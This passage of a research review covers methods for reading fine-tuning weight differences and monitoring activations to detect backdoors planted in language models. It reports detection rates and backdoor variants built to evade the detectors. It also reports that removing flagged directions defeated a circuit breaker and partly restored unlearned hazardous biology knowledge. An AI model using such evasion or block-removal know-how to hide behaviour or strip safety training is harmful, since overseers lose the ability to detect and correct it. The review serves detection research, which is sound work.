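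They tested the lenses on five backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on, which they trained into Qwen3.5-4B. In one, the string «DEPLOY-7» made the model include a remark about whales in its answer. They decoded the four strongest output directions of each writer's diff and combined the resulting lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 tokens. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behavior ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

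For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The highest-ranked whale word for the whale backdoor was first in the backdoored model and 2,099th in the control. But for a LoRA backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. These rankings therefore show that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that a trigger turns refusal off.

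Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, read diffs in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Their method, SITH, works on the product of each attention head's value and output matrices, so rotations inside the head cannot affect the result. It describes each output direction with a few concepts from a dictionary:

1. Choose the concept whose caption vector lies closest to the direction.
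2. Subtract the part of the direction that the chosen concepts explain.
3. Choose the next concept by how well it fits the remainder and how closely it resembles the concepts already chosen, and repeat.

After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the top directions of the diff matched concepts such as "alpine flowers". They matched dog and cat breeds after fine-tuning on pets, and bird species after fine-tuning on birds. A language model judged most of the diff's directions relevant to the fine-tuning subject, for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. But a matching method that favours related concepts can make even a vague direction look coherent. A useful comparison would be to count how many directions from the pet diff the same judge calls relevant to flowers.

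The SVD leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode both u and −u. A list of decoded tokens headed by "sorry" could therefore come from an update that promotes refusals or one that suppresses them. To tell which, we need the sign of vᵀx on real inputs.

### Which inputs excite it

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, started from a 2024 finding by Samyak Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along the top singular vectors of the diff. This is likely but not guaranteed, since inputs can leave the strongest directions idle. Zhong and Raghunathan turned the finding into a monitor:

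1. Compute the SVD of each writer's diff and keep its 20 strongest output directions.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer except the last three, compute the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of that layer's directions, and record the lowest and highest values.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction.
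4. Widen the range to include the new value.

The monitor needs no example of the hidden behavior, and false alarms should become rarer as conversations accumulate. Among n values from similar conversations along one direction, the newest has a 2/n chance of being the lowest or the highest. With t directions, the chance that a new conversation causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n.

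The table shows how often the monitor caught backdoor triggers, and how often it caught questions about material that three other models had been trained to forget or refuse. False alarms are the share of ordinary conversations it flagged.

| Model | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four LoRA backdoors | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with three alternative triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
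| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, two words needed together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| RL on poisoned feedback | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Trained to block harmful content ("circuit breaker") | 95.42% | 0.90% |

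Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.67%. They say this rate is low because two of the model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. However, when they trained a similar model with three invented words as triggers, the monitor caught only 69.70%. Results also depended on how the backdoor was trained. In an earlier version of the experiment, inconsistent training data produced fully fine-tuned models that wrote incoherently. The monitor caught 56% to 99% of their triggered conversations, depending on the type of trigger.

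The monitor compares u with the whole residual stream rather than measuring vᵀx, and other layers can also write along u, so an unusual cosine doesn't prove that the changed weights caused it. The monitor may also respond to the trigger rather than the behavior. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors formed after roughly 250 training steps, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every conversation with a single trigger word or a required pair. Testing the monitor on a model trained to give normal answers to the same triggers would help settle this.

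Petrowitsch and colleagues got closer to vᵀx by using the input directions of the readers. These directions come from the matrices' inputs during training, because each example's gradient is built from the matrix's input. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the early layers matched these directions.

A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. But a trigger word also ranked in the top three in the controls for those three backdoors, so the method finds what the model learned to detect, whether or not detecting it changes the answer. For the other two backdoors, words from the hidden behavior, such as "whale", ranked first, probably because they recur in every triggered answer.

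The same search with the writers' output directions did much worse, ranking the triggers between 625th and 30,565th. This is consistent with the monitor's success, because the search tested isolated tokens, while the monitor covers whole conversations, including the tokens the model generates after the trigger.

It is easiest to measure what excites an update in a rank-1 LoRA. Its matrix B is a single column b and its matrix A is a single row aᵀ, so the correction is α(aᵀx)b. The number aᵀx measures exactly how strongly each token's input excites the update, and one can plot it along a text without computing an SVD. At higher ranks, the individual rows of A have no fixed meaning, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) gives the same update for any invertible r by r matrix M. At rank 1, M is a single number, so only the scale and sign are arbitrary.

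A rank-1 adapter also makes the remaining questions easier to test. One can decode b into words, set aᵀx to zero in one matrix at a time, and see how the answer changes. However, an adapter that covers every layer of Qwen3-4B has 252 values of aᵀx for each token. The results also explain only the adapter, since Ye and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA was almost unrelated to the top direction of a full update.

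### What happens when one removes it

Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions to change behavior. When the monitor flags a direction u, they replace the activation a with

a − (aᵀu)u,

which removes everything that lies along u. If fine-tuning only added a mechanism that blocks some knowledge, removing what it writes should bring the knowledge back.

Steering worked well for the model trained to forget hazardous biology. Its score on a biology test had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2%, and steering raised it to 39.7%. Narrowing the normal ranges raised the score to 56.2%, recovering about 77% of the lost points, but made the monitor flag 8.54% of ordinary conversations. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. In one example, removing three directions in the MLPs of two neighbouring layers changed the model's output from nonsense to a coherent answer. So most of the forgetting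 in this model came from a block that could be removed.

The circuit-breaker model gave a similar result. Without steering, supplying the first words of a compliant answer never made it comply with a harmful request, but with steering the same attack succeeded on 82.08% of requests. Steering failed on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, which mentioned the books again but attributed them to R. L. Stine and invented a planet for one of the creatures. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning on altered facts had changed this model more deeply.

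These experiments show that the directions matter to behavior, and the stable general knowledge scores rule out widespread damage. But the results include no run that removes the same number of random directions, so they don't show that the directions SVD picked out matter more than others in the same layers.

Gentile and colleagues removed directions labeled with background concepts from CLIP's pretrained weight matrices, then tested the model on birds shown in unusual habitats. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead, which lowered accuracy to 45.1%. The same experiment on a fine-tuning diff would test whether the labels given to its directions identify the ones responsible for the new skill.

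Their attempt to suppress unsafe concepts shows why the labels need such a test. They removed directions with labels related to nudity and violence, then measured how often the model retrieved safe material for unsafe queries. The rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries, so removing the directions hardly changed the behavior that their readable labels seemed to describe.

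### Describing the change without an SVD

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own weight changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 rank-1 LoRAs, each of which taught a model to talk about one hidden topic after a trigger code. They then used 4,660 of them to train a separate LoRA, the interpreter. The goal was for a model carrying the interpreter and one of the topic LoRAs to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

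Another language model scored how well the answers matched the true topics of 100 new diffs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the interpreter and 1.21 without it. The interpreter also worked on higher-rank LoRAs and, less reliably, on full fine-tuning. A separate interpreter learned to summarise the news story behind a diff and averaged 4.22. Each interpreter scored close to the minimum on the other's task, at 1.25 and 1.22.

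When Goel and colleagues trained an interpreter to name the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test diffs for each of five models. So the interpreter can describe a model's behavior but can't identify the input that triggers it. It also doesn't identify the weights responsible, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it uses the weight changes or the activations they produce.

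Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary web text, they compute

logit of the fine-tuned model − logit of the original model

for every token in the vocabulary, where a logit is the score before the model turns scores into probabilities. They then count how often each token is among those that fine-tuning raised most. A model trained on documents about baking may raise "cake" slightly even in text about something else, and the count picks this up although the model would almost never write the word there.

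A second version of Diff Mining groups tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, it produced one group for baking and another for programming. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. In models with planted biases, Diff Mining found words related to more than a third of the biases.

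Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text and decodes it into tokens. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL for every mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

Comparing outputs works so well that it is unclear what the weights add. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three kinds of reading on the whale backdoor and on versions built to evade detection. In the "silent" version, training penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. In the "renumbered" version, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units without changing what the model computes. In the "readers only" version, a LoRA changed readers but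 no writers. The table gives the position of the highest-ranked whale word, so a low number means the method found the backdoor.

| Method | Backdoor | Silent | Renumbered | Readers only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight diff, plain projection | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 | 1,454 |
| Weight diff, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 | 2,099 |
| ADL, plain projection | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 | 22,457 |
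| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 | 5,324 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 | 6,409 |

Diff Mining and ADL can find the backdoor only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text, while the weight diff can reveal it without one because the changed weights are present even when no input activates them. The silent version is a strong attack because its training penalised the words the test looks for, though other traces of the behavior may have survived. But the weight diff fails to reveal the backdoor when the change is in the readers or when someone renumbers the units, neither of which affects Diff Mining or ADL.

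Measuring directions separately can also distinguish changes that a single activation measure mixes together. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged prompts by the size of the activation difference between the original and fine-tuned models. Across the five models trained with poisoned feedback, this caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those too. Their monitor, which measures directions separately, caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model.

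### Planted behaviors and ordinary post-training

Most of these successes involve one narrow behavior that researchers planted. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoored models, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behavior. If a developer hid a few examples in a large instruction dataset, the strongest directions might mostly reflect the legitimate training. The models trained with poisoned feedback are a partial exception. Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with a raw base model, so the diffs also included safety training.

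Even a planted behavior may not be in the strongest direction. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors made the model criticize Elon Musk. With the plain projection and one direction per layer, the highest-ranked critical word was 1,461st, but it rose to 31st with eight directions per layer. Ordinary instruction tuning also spreads its strength over many directions, as in Altaf's SFT run.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on the released instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the ones with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what those conversations had in common. These labels mentioned emoji 26 times for Qwen, once for OLMo and twice for Llama, which suggested that Qwen's training involved emoji more than the others' did. On 50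 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

The emoji test confirms a difference between Qwen and the other two models, Llama and OLMo. But the number of mentions is a poor measure of the behavior, because Llama had more mentions than OLMo and used emoji far less. The labels also missed some topics, such as politics, which appeared in 1.7% to 3.7% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled but in none of the OLMo labels. They suggest that training examples don't always change behavior, which is plausible, but a direction may also be too weak or too mixed to receive a clear label.

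Many labels were vague, such as "Highlighted tokens are mid-word pieces across multilingual assistant responses". For one Llama direction, the most extreme conversation was about Chinese political ideology, but only one of the other nine conversations in the summary was about the same subject. The rest covered topics including programming, Japanese translation and the First World War, so a label based only on the top example would have been wrong.

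### From a label to a circuit

None of these experiments identifies the component that uses what a direction writes. The J-lens comes closest, but it adds up the effects of every route from a layer to the output. It can estimate that a direction will eventually make the word "sorry" more likely without identifying the attention head or MLP that turns the direction's effect into a refusal.

The backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would be a good case for tracing the whole route:

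1. Run harmful prompts with and without the trigger, and find the changed directions whose vᵀx differs most between the two.
2. Subtract σ(vᵀx)u, the part that each of these directions adds, and check whether the model refuses again.
3. Subtract it only from the input of one later component at a time, leaving the input of every other component as it was. If the model refuses again, that component carries the effect.
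4. Repeat the last two steps with unrelated directions, scaled so that they remove an equally large part of the activation.

Unlike the cosine monitor, the first step measures how inputs excite the changed weights. The controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained would provide another comparison, because they received the same trigger but kept refusing. A direction that the trigger excites equally in the control and the backdoored model probably detects the trigger, while one that it excites only in the backdoored model is a better candidate for the switch.
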